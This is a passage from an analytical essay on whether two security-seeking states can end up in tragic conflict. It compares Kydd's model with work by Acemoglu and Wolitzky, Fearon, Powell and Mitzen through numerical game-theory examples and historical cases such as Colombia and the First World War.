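Conflicts in the model are far more likely to be tragic when only one side attacks. Both sides attack in 3,344 of the 4,816 conflicts, and only 2 per cent of these are tragic. In the other 1,472, one side attacks an opponent that is showing restraint, and 78 per cent are tragic. The attacker in these cases is usually a frightened security seeker, because most states recognise a greedy opponent and don't hold back against it. Real greedy states can wait for an opponent that trusts them, so the share of actual surprise attacks that are tragic should be lower. Still, an unprovoked attack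 isn't sure proof that the attacker is greedy.

The small tragic share can also hide a large danger to security seekers. In the same example, 19 per cent of meetings between two security seekers end in conflict. If half of all actors were greedy, that figure would not change, but the tragic share would be only 6 per cent because greedy actors would cause many more fights. The tragic share therefore supports Kydd's view of wars overall, but it does not measure the risk that one peaceful state will end up fighting another.

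Arena doubts that Kydd's model explains the Cold War and is surprised that Kydd thinks it does. In the model, states are more likely to be right about an open rival than about a secretive one, and stronger states are more likely to be expansionist. The United States in 1945 was the more open of the two superpowers and had an unprecedented military advantage. Yet Kydd found some evidence that Soviet leaders did not believe the United States was a security seeker, and he concluded that the United States was a security seeker and the Soviet Union was not.

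One case can't refute a claim about proportions, since even readings that are 99 per cent accurate are sometimes wrong, and a greedy Soviet government would have claimed to be suspicious whatever it believed. But Arena's complaint shows how little the model settles about a single conflict. If observers read an open state correctly 99 per cent of the time and a closed one 90 per cent of the time, most tragic conflicts between them start because the open state misreads the closed one. An American historian applying Kydd's theory strictly would have to check Washington's reading of Moscow at least as carefully as Moscow's reading of Washington.

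### Misreading an act instead of a type

Acemoglu and Wolitzky accept Kydd's result for a game that ends after one choice, but they object that states interact repeatedly, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows. The two models also differ in what states can misread, which is a signal of each other's type from outside the game in Kydd's chapter and the other side's latest action in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model.

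Two actors, North and South, take turns moving first, North in odd-numbered rounds and South in even-numbered ones. The first mover chooses restraint or aggression, and the other gets a reading of that choice before replying. An observer mistakes restraint for aggression with a small probability e, but never mistakes aggression for restraint. Payoffs depend on what the actors really did, and each actor's type stays the same throughout. A greedy actor always attacks, so an observer who reads restraint even once knows that the other actor is a security seeker.

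Moving in turn makes peace easier. A security seeker that attacks first gains nothing, because the other side sees the attack and strikes back. The advantage of striking first, g, therefore drops out of its calculation. Restraint pays 1 if the other side is a security seeker and reads it correctly, and it loses l otherwise. A security seeker with mistrust m will show restraint in the first move if m is no higher than

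1 − l / ((1 + l)(1 − e)).

With l at one half and e at 1 per cent, this cutoff is 0.66, compared with 0.5 when both sides choose at once. It is the higher of the two whenever e is smaller than g / (1 + l), which is one third here. If the first mover's mistrust is below the cutoff, the outcome in which everyone always attacks can't last either, because the first mover would do better by showing restraint. Acemoglu and Wolitzky conclude that moving first doesn't in itself cause conflict, provided that misreadings are rare.

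Suppose that North and South are both security seekers, that each initially sees a 10 per cent chance that the other is greedy, and that g and l are one half. North shows restraint in the first round, but South misreads it as an attack. Out of 1,000 possible Norths, 100 are greedy and would appear to attack. Of the 900 security seekers, 9 would also appear to attack because South misread their restraint. South's mistrust therefore rises to 100 out of 109, or 92 per cent. This is far above the cutoff, so South strikes back and attacks again in the second round, when it moves first.

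What happens next depends on whether North knows that South has made a mistake. If both sides can see each other's readings, North knows why South attacked. South would have attacked after that reading whether it was greedy or a frightened security seeker, so North learns nothing about South's type from the attack, and North's mistrust stays at 10 per cent. In the third round North shows restraint again, and there is a 99 per cent chance that South reads it correctly and learns that North is a security seeker. In that case, the quarrel ends after two rounds.

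Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that, in general, two security seekers end up at peace with probability 1 if both can see how each side's actions are read. Misreadings can delay peace but can't prevent it, however unlucky the two are at the start, because one of them keeps showing restraint until the other reads it correctly.

### Private misperceptions and permanent conflict

One government usually can't see what another has concluded. Acemoglu and Wolitzky give the example of a country that can't tell whether its military budget looks normal or provocative to a neighbour, or whether the neighbour blames a border skirmish on a hot-headed lieutenant or a change of strategy. They call a misreading private when the actor whose behaviour was misread doesn't know it.

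Suppose South's misreading was private. North sees only that South attacked in the second round, after North showed restraint. A security-seeking South may have misread North's first move, or it may have shown restraint that North misread as an attack. Out of 1,000 possible Souths, 100 are greedy. Of the 900 security seekers, 9 would have misread North and attacked, and North would have misread the restraint of about 9 of the other 891. North's mistrust is therefore 100 out of roughly 118, or 85 per cent.

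This is also above the cutoff of 0.66, so North attacks in the third round. South already thought North was probably greedy, so it expected the attack and keeps attacking. Each side now expects the other to attack whether or not it is greedy, so neither learns anything from further attacks and their mistrust stays the same. The two security seekers fight forever because of a single error in the first round, even though neither reasoned badly.

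Acemoglu and Wolitzky discuss a similar 2013 result by Rohner, Thoenig and Zilibotti. In the 2013 paper's "war trap", only one side is uncertain about the other, and observers can err in either direction. Here too, learning stops because peaceful and hostile opponents come to behave alike.

The fact that adversaries disagree about who started a quarrel doesn't show that both are security seekers. Richard English, a historian of the Irish Republican Army, has said of the two sides in Northern Ireland that "we all have different starting points for evil". At a conference in 2022, the American defence secretary and the Chinese defence minister each accused the other side of changing the status quo over Taiwan. Most Americans thought a visit to the island by Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, was consistent with that status quo, while China saw it as an escalation.

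Permanent conflict need not be common, either. In the example, North and South get stuck only if South misreads North's first move, which happens once in 100 times. They can recover from later errors. If South reads the first move correctly and North then misreads South's restraint, South already knows that North is a security seeker, so it can work out what went wrong and keep showing restraint until North notices. If 10 per cent of actors are greedy, 8,100 of every 10,000 pairs consist of two security seekers, and 81 of those end up in permanent conflict. Another 1,900 pairs fight because at least one actor is greedy. Conflicts between security seekers are therefore about 4 per cent of all conflicts, which Kydd would surely call small. That share also falls in proportion to the error rate, as he claimed.

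A higher error rate can even help the two sides escape conflict. If observers misread restraint 5 per cent of the time, South's mistrust after an alarming first reading is 69 per cent, still above the cutoff of 65, and it attacks. But North knows that errors are common, so its own mistrust rises only to 53 per cent. It therefore shows restraint in the third round, and the conflict normally ends there. In this example permanent conflict is possible only if fewer than about 3 in 100 acts of restraint are misread. An actor that believes its opponent almost never misreads restraint has little reason to see a hostile reply as an honest mistake.

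The trap also depends on the assumption that actors care only about the current round, which Acemoglu and Wolitzky make to keep the analysis manageable. This leaves out most of what Kydd wrote about reassurance. North gives up in the third round because restraint would lose it 0.27 on average in that round. But North still thinks there is a 15 per cent chance that South is a security seeker, and if so, restraint will very probably bring lasting peace, worth 1 in every later round. The chance of peace in just two later rounds is enough to outweigh the expected loss, so if North looked that far ahead, it would try restraint and the trap would no longer hold.

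The size of the loss also changes this calculation. If l is 4 and North's mistrust is 85 per cent, North loses more than 3 on average from one act of restraint and would need about 22 later rounds to make up for it. A government that fears conquest may reasonably decide not to try restraint, and one that expects to lose office in a few years has even less reason to.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky recognise that leaders who look ahead could end a trap by showing restraint during a conflict, and that some leaders can act in ways that others are less likely to misread. Their example is Nelson Mandela, who wore the jersey of South Africa's national team at the 1995 Rugby World Cup and handed the trophy to its Afrikaner captain. The jersey had until then stood for apartheid, so his actions would have been hard to mistake for a threat. They leave a formal model of such leadership to future research, so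 it isn't known how much it would weaken the trap.

### Short memories and recurring conflict

Acemoglu and Wolitzky's strongest argument against Kydd comes from a version of the model in which leaders don't know the history of the relationship. Each round, new leaders take over on one side and see only what the other side appeared to do last. If they find themselves in a conflict, they can't tell whether it began with a greedy neighbour or a mistake long ago.

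Leaders in this position can still judge how strongly an existing conflict indicates greed. A hostile act in the first round is strong evidence of greed, because there has been only one chance for an error. By the sixth round there have been six chances, and an error at any of them would have started a conflict that was still going on. With the same numbers as before, the mistrust of a leader who sees an attack is 92 per cent after one round, 85 after two, 69 after five and 65.5 after six. That last figure is below the cutoff of 66.3, so in the seventh round the leader who moves first shows restraint, whatever the other side did last. If the other side is a security seeker and reads this correctly, peace returns. Six rounds later the same thing happens again.

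Peace lasts until one side misreads an act of restraint, and the conflict that follows continues until the next fresh start, when the cycle begins again. Acemoglu and Wolitzky stress that when misreadings become rarer, there are fewer conflicts, but each one is stronger evidence that the other side is hostile, because an innocent explanation is less plausible. Leaders therefore wait longer before they try peace again. They try every 6 rounds when the chance of a misreading is 1 in 100, and every 58 rounds when it is 1 in 1,000. As a result, the fraction of time that two security seekers spend in conflict doesn't go to zero, however small the chance of error.

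Acemoglu and Wolitzky say that Kydd's prediction of rare tragic conflict holds for one-shot games but not for their game, where the result is closer to the view of structural realists such as Waltz and Mearsheimer that tragic conflict is quite prevalent. They have shown that better information need not eliminate tragic conflict, but not that it is prevalent, since its frequency in their model depends on the values of mistrust and l.

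In the running example, an actor has a 1 per cent chance of being in conflict in the first round of each cycle, 2 per cent in the second, and so on up to 5.9 per cent in the sixth. The average is 3.4 per cent. If errors fall to 1 in 1,000, the average falls only to 2.9 per cent, and it never goes below 2.8 per cent however rare errors become. Two security seekers are therefore at peace for about 97 rounds in 100.

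| Starting mistrust | Loss from attack (l) | Time in conflict, errors 1 in 100 | Time in conflict, errors 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 3.4% | 2.9% |
| 5% | 0.5 | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 4 | 26% | 25% |

The last row is the most serious problem for Kydd's argument. When a surprise attack is very harmful, leaders need a lot of reassurance before they will try again, and two security seekers spend a quarter of their time fighting. If 10 per cent of all actors are greedy and greedy actors are always in conflict, about half of all the fighting is tragic, and improving the readings a hundredfold would hardly change that. In the first row the tragic share is 11 to 13 per cent. Kydd's model also produced a large tragic share when l was 4 and readings were poor, but 99 per cent accuracy removed most of it. The two models disagree most about states that could lose everything to a first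 strike, and specifically about whether better intelligence would help them.

The better model for such a state depends on its memory. Few governments forget as completely as the leaders in this model do. Archives, treaties and permanent diplomats preserve some record of how a quarrel began, though each side may keep a different record. With full memory, the tragic share in the example was only 4 per cent. Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out that even without forgetting, beliefs can spend long periods far from the truth if states' types change from time to time, because old evidence then loses its value. That seems the more realistic reason to doubt Kydd's expectation that states will usually come to believe what is true, since new governments sometimes want different things from their predecessors.

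Acemoglu and Wolitzky say the exact timetable of fresh starts is an artefact of assuming that every leader knows what round it is. In a related 2014 model, where leaders can't count the rounds, cycles still occur but at irregular intervals.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky use Colombia as their historical illustration. The Liberal and Conservative parties fought civil wars in 1851, 1854, 1859–63, 1876, 1884–85, 1895 and 1899–1902. After about four decades of relative peace, the murder of the Liberal leader Jorge Eliécer Gaitán in 1948 brought mobs onto the streets of Bogotá. The Conservatives interpreted the unrest as a Liberal move against them, and their reaction led to a long civil war. In 1957 the parties agreed to share power. Hard-liners such as the Conservative Laureano Gómez arranged the agreement, which suggests to Acemoglu and Wolitzky that neither side had become gentler.

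The stops and starts look like the model's cycles, and the Conservatives' reading of the Bogotá riots looks like the kind of error that starts one. But the Conservatives also feared that the Liberals were becoming popular enough to shut them out of power permanently, and two parties might fight over that even if neither misread the other. Nothing in the story shows that both parties were security seekers, either. Parties that each wanted to dominate the other, and that made peace whenever they were exhausted, would have produced much the same pattern.

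### How often governments misread each other

All these figures depend on the error rate, which nobody has measured well. Acemoglu and Wolitzky say that researchers understand it less well than mistrust, which several studies link to past violence. In Uganda, for example, people who had lived through ethnic conflict in the early 2000s trusted others less afterwards. The two economists speculate that misreadings are more frequent when the two sides share little history, when operations are covert or cyber and so hard to observe, and when the press is controlled or fragmented. A freer press can give foreigners a truer picture, but it also spreads rumours and conspiracy theories.

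The closest they come to citing direct evidence is a study of a message that reached the wrong audience. In the late 2000s some Croatian villages could pick up Serbian radio stations whose nationalist programmes were meant for Serbs. DellaVigna and colleagues found that people in these villages voted more for extreme Croatian nationalists and painted more anti-Serbian graffiti. The broadcasters may not have had Croatian listeners in mind, as in a private misperception. But the programmes really were nationalist, so it isn't obvious that the listeners misread them.

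In the memory model, a mediator who only helped the two sides read each other more accurately would do little to reduce conflict. The table shows that cutting errors tenfold reduces the time in conflict from 3.4 per cent to 2.9. Halving the initial mistrust instead reduces it to 2.0, and doing both reduces it to 1.4. Acemoglu and Wolitzky therefore argue that international organisations should try to reduce mistrust and misreading together.

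They see more promise in letting each side find out when the other has misread it, since this would turn a private misperception into a public one, and public ones always ended in peace. They add that the necessary communication may be hard to achieve. A telephone call isn't enough, because a South that attacked out of greed would also claim that it had only misread North's last move. The claim gives North no reason to change its mind unless North can check it, for instance by examining the radar track or the intercepted order that alarmed South. Governments seldom hand over such material to an adversary they have just attacked.

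## Whether known security seekers could still fight

If South could show North the radar track that had alarmed it, and North could prove its own peaceful aims, each would know the other was a security seeker and their quarrel over misread moves would end. Schweller can't see what such states would have to fear, and Kydd's 1997 subtitle implies that they would not fight. But several theorists have described ways for states to end up in conflict even when neither is mistaken about the other's present aims. In many of these accounts, the conflict still depends on greed or the fear of it.

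Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* describes two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other by stealth, but would rather live in peace than risk an open gunfight. Each knows what the other wants. They may still fight, because neither can convincingly promise not to shoot the other in the back. But this would not be a fight between security seekers, because a gunslinger who most wants to shoot the other by stealth has the greedy actor's payoffs from the one-shot game.

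### Fear that feeds on itself

A purer case is a one-shot game between two security seekers, North and South, who know each other's type. Both like mutual restraint best, but if North expects South to attack, North should attack too. North can be unsure whether South will attack even though it knows South's preferences.

In this case, North fears South because South fears North, and South fears North because North fears South. Nobody is greedy or suspects anyone of greed. As a matter of logic, then, rational security seekers who know each other's aims can fight. This contradicts Kydd's argument that every layer of fear depends on the thought that somebody might be greedy.

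Kydd set this outcome aside, arguing that players who trust each other enough will choose a better equilibrium when one is available. That is reasonable for two governments with embassies in each other's capitals, since both do worse in the hostile outcome and either can suggest the peaceful one. But a promise of restraint is weaker evidence than it seems. In the one-shot game, a state gets 1 from attacking a restrained opponent and 0 from attacking an aggressive one, so even a state that is about to attack wants the other side to hold back. North would therefore like South to believe its promise whether or not North means to keep it. The promise can still help by leading both sides to expect restraint, since neither then gains by attacking.

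Visible acts work better than promises. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's turn-taking model, low mistrust and rare errors rule out the outcome in which everyone attacks. Between known security seekers mistrust is zero, so only errors matter. Suppose that both sides have come to expect nothing but attack, and that North, moving first, shows restraint instead. South reads the act correctly with probability 1 − e and replies with restraint, which is worth 1 to North. Otherwise South attacks and North loses l. Restraint is therefore better for North than attacking when e is less than

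1 / (1 + l).

When l is one half, the hostile outcome can last only if South misreads at least two thirds of North's acts of restraint. When l is 4, it can last only if South misreads at least a fifth of them. Once both sides expect restraint, misreadings do no harm, because South knows that North is a security seeker and can treat a hostile-looking move as a misreading and still hold back.

This depends on South having time to respond to an attack. If a state could destroy its rival's forces before the rival responded, the two would be playing the simultaneous game, whatever order they moved in. Self-fulfilling fear is therefore most plausible between states that can each disarm the other by surprise, and much less plausible between states that can try a small act of restraint, see the response and try again.

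Taking turns also helps when everyone knows that A is a security seeker but A distrusts B. In the one-shot game both attack, because A fears that B is greedy. If B moves first instead, it can hold back knowing that A would answer restraint with restraint. When A misreads one act in a hundred and l is one half, B's expected payoff is 0.985 from holding back and zero from attacking. A doesn't need to know whether B is greedy, because it can wait and respond to what B does.

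If B is a security seeker, the two keep the peace 99 times in 100, however much A distrusts B. Even a greedy B with the payoffs in the earlier table would do better to hold back, since A would respond to an attack by attacking. (Acemoglu and Wolitzky rule this out by assuming that greedy actors always attack.) A known security seeker can therefore let a neighbour it distrusts move first, if it would survive an attack it could see coming.

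In another group of models, slight doubt about the other side's beliefs decides the outcome. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, study two players who almost certainly prefer that neither should arm, with a small chance that either is the kind who always arms. Under some conditions both arm, because players only slightly inclined to arm expect those more inclined to do so. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2010), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, also find that fear of the other's next move limits cooperation when information is noisy. In Acharya and Ramsay's model, the fear starts from the chance that military technology favours attack so strongly that both states have the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma. A state attacks if its intelligence shows this. A state with slightly better news thinks the other has probably had worse news, so it attacks too,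 and so on for states with better news still. The fear spreads this way only if a state needs more than an even chance that the other will hold back, as it does when its threshold is 89 per cent but not when it is 20. Talk seldom helps in this model, although Acharya and Ramsay suspect that costly signals often would. In all these models, the fear starts from the chance that someone would rather attack than share in restraint, either because that actor is greedy or because circumstances give everyone a greedy actor's payoffs.

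### When one side is losing power

Fearon's 1995 article also explains how two states can fight even when each knows everything relevant about the other. Suppose that A and B divide something worth 1 in each period, and that the winner of a war would get all of it forever. A has a 0.7 chance of winning a war today but will have only a 0.3 chance from the next period on. War would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1 per period. Each side values a payoff one period away at 0.9 of the same payoff now, so a payoff of 1 in every period is worth 10 in total.

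War now is worth (0.7 − 0.1) × 10, or 6, to A. If A keeps the peace, the most B can offer it today is the whole prize, worth 1. From the next period on, A would probably lose a war, so B needs to leave it only 0.2 a period to prevent one, which is worth 1.8 today. Peace is therefore worth at most 2.8 to A, so A attacks.

Both sides know the war is wasteful. If B gave A 0.6 in every period, A would get 6 without fighting and B would get 4, twice what B can expect from war. B would promise this today, but once it is stronger it will do better by cutting A's share to 0.2, and no authority can hold it to its promise. Fearon stresses that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it expects to be attacked.

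*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that the danger comes from large and rapid shifts in power. If A's chance of winning fell by 4 points a period for ten periods instead of by 40 points at once, B could keep the peace by leaving A 0.96 in the first period and a little less in each later one. A would never do better by fighting. At the start of the example, A will accept a fall of at most about 4.4 points in one period.

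Whether this can happen between security seekers depends on why B would cut A's share. In the example, B does it because it can. War is worth 6 to A only because A values winning B's share as well as keeping its own. So both are greedy in the sense used in the one-shot game.

The result changes if neither side wants what belongs to the other. Suppose each owns half of the prize. Victory then only makes A's own half secure, so war now is worth (0.7 × 0.5 − 0.1) × 10, or 2.5. If B never uses its later advantage, A keeps its half and peace is worth 5, so A has no reason to fight. If B squeezes A as hard as it can from the next period on, peace is worth only 0.95. The shift in power therefore leads A to attack only if A thinks the chance that B will leave it alone is below 38 per cent.

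The same holds for the advantage of striking first. Suppose whichever side strikes first has a 0.65 chance of winning. In the game over the whole prize, each side can expect 0.55 a period from striking first, and no division of a prize worth 1 gives both sides that much. If each state wants only its own half, it can expect 0.225 from striking first and 0.5 from peace.

A state that wanted only to be safe might still use an advantage. If B expected to grow weak again, it might seize a border fortress while it could. But it would do so because it feared what A might do later, so fear of greed would again explain the act.

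Disputed ownership is harder to classify. Two states may each believe that the same province is rightfully theirs and see taking it as recovering their own property. They can understand each other perfectly and still face Fearon's problem, because the side that is growing stronger will later settle the dispute in its favour. Neither wants anything beyond what it thinks it owns. But each would take the province if the other did nothing, and preferring to exploit the other's restraint makes an actor greedy in Kydd's sense, at least on that issue. Many real disputes look like this one, so its classification matters more than the rest of the example.

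### Neighbours whose aims may change

Mitzen (2006), in *Ontological Security in World Politics*, observes that even an accurate view of a state's present intentions reveals little about its future ones. Jervis had pointed out that leaders can't bind their successors. A state might therefore attack a neighbour whose current government it knows to be peaceful, because it fears the next government.

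The risk that a neighbour will turn greedy is seldom a good reason for war if the balance of power is steady. In the one-shot game, exploiting a restrained neighbour is worth half as much as peace, so even a state that would lose four times the value of peace in a surprise attack shows restraint until its mistrust reaches 11 per cent. If the neighbour has a 2 per cent chance of turning greedy and attacking in any year, attacking first is justified only if the loss from a surprise attack would be about 25 times the value of a year's peace. A state that stays equally strong can also wait until the neighbour has changed, and fight then if it must.

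Waiting becomes dangerous if the state is losing power. A and B again each own half of the prize and want no more, and A's chance of winning a war is about to drop from 0.7 to 0.3. Both governments are security seekers, and both know it. But in each later period B may get a new government that will take as much from A as it can and will stay in power. If the chance of this is 2 per cent a period, peace is worth 4.3 to A and war only 2.5. A attacks only if the chance is above about 14 per cent.

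If a period is a year, A expects a change for the worse within about seven years. Few peaceful governments look that precarious, but one facing a likely revolution might. If its neighbour attacked, the conflict would be tragic in the sense used since the first section, because both sides are security seekers when the war begins and neither has misjudged the other or reasoned badly. Greed is only a future possibility. Kydd's models exclude this case because they assume, for mathematical convenience, that each actor's type never changes.

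A security seeker may also attack a peaceful neighbour to keep a greedy state from capturing its forces. In 1807 Britain bombarded Copenhagen, the capital of neutral Denmark, and took the Danish fleet to keep Napoleon from using it. Britain could have been certain of Denmark's peaceful intentions and still attacked, because it feared French greed.

### Arming for a better bargain

Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018) models two states that decide in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. Arms deter attack and can take territory, but they also give a state more influence over other disputes, such as those about trade, fishing or a third country's politics. States may therefore have reason to arm against a neighbour that they don't expect to invade.

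A simplified example shows how much this can waste. Suppose that two states, each certain of the other's aims, dispute issues worth 1 in each period, and that each gets a share equal to its share of their combined arms. If the other state spends y, a state that spends x gets x / (x + y) − x. Each does best, given what the other does, when both spend one quarter. They then spend half of the total value on arms and divide the issues equally, as they would have done with equal and much smaller forces.

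Two patient states could agree to spend almost nothing. A state that cheated could take everything for one period, but both would then return to the expensive pattern. With a discount factor of 0.9, keeping the agreement is worth 5 to each state and cheating is worth 3.25, so neither cheats.

But this calculation assumes that the victim can still retaliate. If a state could use a secret build-up to conquer a nearly disarmed neighbour, the neighbour could not punish it later, and greater patience would make conquest more attractive because its gains last. Both states would then have to keep enough arms to make such an attack unprofitable.

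If neither state wanted the other's territory and they had no dispute, neither would have a reason to arm against the other. The amount they spend in the example is proportional to the value of what they dispute, and each would take all of it if the other were unarmed. Both are therefore greedy on those issues, although neither may wish to conquer the other. A government that wants better fishing rights is hardly an aggressor, so a costly arms competition can arise from very little greed. The model explains arming between states that know they are safe from each other's ambitions far better than it explains war between them, and Kydd's claim that security seekers do not fight was never meant to imply that they have no disputes.

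### Attachment to a familiar enemy

Mitzen looks for a cause of conflict other than wanting more. She argues that states need "ontological security", a stable sense of who they are, as well as physical safety. Individuals get this sense from routines, above all from settled relationships with other people. Someone who had to reconsider every possible danger each morning could not act, so people settle most questions by habit. They then become attached to the relationships that supply the habit, including harmful ones. Mitzen's example is a battered wife who resists leaving her husband partly because her sense of who she is depends on the marriage.

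She extends the argument to states. To the possible objection that a state has no self to protect, she replies that a state has no body either, yet scholars routinely assume that it seeks physical survival. A state can cease to exist without any of its citizens having to die, as East Germany did. Citizens also draw part of their identity from their nation's difference from others, so they have a stake in relationships that keep the difference clear. She thinks this could help explain political scientist Deborah Larson's finding that American leaders as different as John Foster Dulles, John F. Kennedy, Richard Nixon and Ronald Reagan reacted to Soviet acts with similar, often irrational distrust.

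On this view, a long rivalry can become a routine that gives both sides their identity. Each knows what the other will do and what its own part is, and peace would bring the deep uncertainty that the rivalry keeps away. Structural realists think uncertainty causes conflict, whereas Mitzen thinks states may hold on to a conflict because it gives them certainty. She illustrates this with the later Cold War and with Israeli-Palestinian relations after the Oslo agreements of the 1990s. She suggests that in each case both sides could be described as mainly wanting assurance that the other would not destroy them, which years of constant contact had failed to give.

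Mitzen writes that rational security seekers could become attached to conflict in this way, but parts of her account make it doubtful that such actors are rational. Actors don't weigh their options or take in new information while they follow a routine. She distinguishes flexible attachment, in which an actor can step back from its habits, from rigid attachment, in which it clings to them for their own sake. Flexible actors can update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, so if both sides are flexible, Kydd's argument that they will learn about each other applies. Rigid actors respond to surprising good news with anxiety and retreat into habit, which Mitzen says can lead decision-makers to act irrationally. Kydd expected bias to cause some conflicts, so rigid attachment is consistent with his claim.

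The idea is a problem for Kydd's argument if identity is something states value rather than a habit they can't examine. Suppose a steady rivalry adds a benefit k to the payoff from mutual aggression, which was 0 in the earlier table. If k is 1, a security seeker needs a 67 per cent chance of meeting restraint before it will hold back, up from 50 per cent. If k is 3, the payoffs are 3 for mutual aggression, 2 for mutual restraint and 1 for exploiting a restrained opponent.

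An actor with these payoffs prefers mutual restraint to exploiting the other's restraint, so it passes the test for a security seeker, but it prefers the rivalry to both. Two such actors can know each other's type perfectly, reason correctly and still choose conflict. Kydd's assumption that trusting players pick the better equilibrium no longer prevents this, because mutual aggression is the better equilibrium in this game.

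For this to happen, the comfort of a familiar enemy has to outweigh everything the two sides lose by not being at peace. That is conceivable for a cold rivalry that consists mostly of speeches and military parades, but much harder to believe of a war that kills large numbers of people.

Mitzen says that her article develops a concept and that her cases do not test it. The experiments she cites, in which reminders of death made people cling more to their own group, concern individuals rather than states. Her cases also have other explanations. Private misperceptions can produce equally lasting rivalries even if neither state is attached to the rivalry, and Israelis and Palestinians dispute the ownership of land, so it may be that neither side's aims were purely defensive. Her theory does make a prediction that could distinguish it from Kydd's. If she is right, a sudden generous gesture from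 a rival should sometimes make a state attached to the rivalry more hostile, even when that state is sure the gesture is genuine.

### How much the definition decides

If a security seeker must prefer mutual restraint to exploiting the other's restraint, Fearon's gunslingers don't count as security seekers. Neither do the states that divide a prize in his example of shifting power, or the states that arm to win disputes. Mitzen's contented rivals, who don't want victory, still count. To exclude them, the definition has to require that a security seeker wants only to keep what it has in peace.

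Even under this strict definition, self-fulfilling fear could still lead security seekers to fight. It requires no greed, now or later, and no error. But one side can usually end it with a visible act of restraint, and it is a serious danger only where a first strike could leave the other side unable to reply. Preventive war against a peaceful neighbour also remains possible if the definition covers only what a government wants today. It is ruled out if the neighbour is known to want nothing but safety for ever, although no real state could establish that about itself, let alone about its successors.

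Under a strict definition, Kydd's claim is almost true but applies to very few states, because most governments have a border, a fishery or a lost province where they would take more if nobody resisted. Under a looser definition that allows such limited claims, security seekers are common, but they can fight whenever power shifts quickly enough and neither side can commit itself to a fair settlement.

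## What the historical cases show

If security seekers are as common as the looser definition implies, history should contain some wars between them. Scholars have argued for decades over the most likely examples, and none has convinced everyone.

In a clear case of security seekers fighting each other, neither government would want anything the other held, and the side that struck first would not have done so if it had known this. A historian could check by examining what leaders said in private, what each state did when it could have expanded at no risk, and how the winner used its victory. The historian would need evidence about both sides, because archives often show that an attacker was afraid but not whether it had good reason to be.

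Public statements are poor evidence of whether a state fought for security, because nearly every government claims to be fighting in self-defence. When Germany invaded Poland in September 1939, Hitler told the Reichstag that German soldiers were returning Polish fire. Private statements are better evidence, though leaders who want an empire can sincerely feel threatened by whoever stands in their way.

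Conduct is also a poor guide to motives because often the most telling thing a state did was to start the war, which is what the historian wants to explain. Applying Kydd's advice to outsiders mechanically makes this worse. In the earlier example with 80 per cent security seekers, the outbreak of a conflict raised the chance that at least one side was greedy from 36 to 75 per cent. A historian who assigned motives by that rule would find greed behind three wars in four, and the finding would seem to confirm Kydd's theory, but only because the theory had produced it. A historian who instead treated every expression of fear as proof of a wish for safety would classify almost every war as a tragedy. Kydd doesn't offer the historical chapters of his 2005 book as tests of his models, which avoids this circularity but leaves open how often tragic wars occur.

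### Counting wars that began in fear

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter called a war pre-emptive if the attacker acted out of fear rather than greed, striking mainly because it expected to be attacked soon. He found three among the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and the Six-Day War of 1967.

Three of 67 wars is under 5 per cent, which is evidence against the view that fear often leads states to attack each other suddenly. Reiter's explanation is partly political. A state that strikes first looks like the aggressor and may lose allies, so even a government that sees a military advantage in surprise has reason to wait. The one-shot game leaves out these political consequences, which lower g, the payoff from striking first.

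The count is much weaker evidence about fear in general, because Reiter's definition excludes the seizure of buffer zones and preventive wars, in which a state fights now because it fears being weaker later. Lindley's *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* counts pre-emptive and preventive wars together and finds far more. They make up 19–33 per cent of the 79 major wars between states since the Napoleonic Wars, depending on the coding rules, and Lindley's best estimate is 29 per cent, or about 23 wars. Their share rose from 15–18 per cent between 1815 and 1900 to 30–39 per cent after 1945.

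A war between two security seekers has to begin in fear, so Lindley's estimate is a rough upper limit on the share of wars that are tragic, though it may miss some seizures of buffer zones. The true share must be lower, since some frightened attackers were right about their opponents. If half the targets in those 23 wars were security seekers, which is only a guess, about 15 per cent of major wars would be tragic. Kydd could accept that figure, and so could most of his critics, since it would mean about a dozen major wars that nobody needed to fight.

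In *The Past and Future of War*, Lebow uses a data set of wars since 1648 and finds that states fought mainly for standing, with security a secondary motive. He thinks the most aggressive states have been rising powers that want recognition and dominant powers that want hegemony. That supports Kydd, if a state that fights for rank counts as greedy. But Lebow also finds that states seldom chose the largest wars, which happened because leaders misjudged their opponents' resolve or strength.

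### The First World War

In the last days of July 1914, Russia and Germany behaved much like two frightened actors in Kydd's models, and both had real grounds for thinking it dangerous to wait. Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July, partly because its generals feared that delay would leave it unprepared for a German attack. Germany's war plan depended on defeating France before the large, slow Russian army was ready, so each day of Russian preparation made the plan more likely to fail. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August.

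Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, later blamed the First World War on the arms purchases of the preceding years. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite his account, in which each side took the other's purchases as hostile and responded with more arms and tighter alliances. They also report the view of many scholars that no European leader truly wanted a major war. In *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) recalls Van Evera's argument that governments went to war because they wrongly believed conquest would be easy. In the one-shot game, this means leaders overestimated both g and l, so they demanded far more trust than the military situation required. Kydd's claim doesn't cover this mistake well, because the mistake was about weapons rather than motives. Two security seekers with accurate views of each other's aims could both make it.

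Other scholars think Germany acted deliberately. Barry Posen told The International Security Podcast that very many theorists would accept that German motives in 1914 were significantly preventive, an argument he associates above all with Dale Copeland. Russia was carrying out a large military programme due to finish around 1917. In the spring of 1914, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, had urged the foreign minister to bring about a war before Russia completed it.

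This is still a war of fear, but it also depends on what the declining state believes its rival will do. In the earlier example of two states that each owned half of a prize, the declining one attacked only if it saw less than a 38 per cent chance that its stronger rival would leave it alone. German leaders were pessimistic about what Russia would do with its strength. Russia had ambitions, particularly at the Turkish Straits, but few involved German territory, so German leaders may have been too pessimistic.

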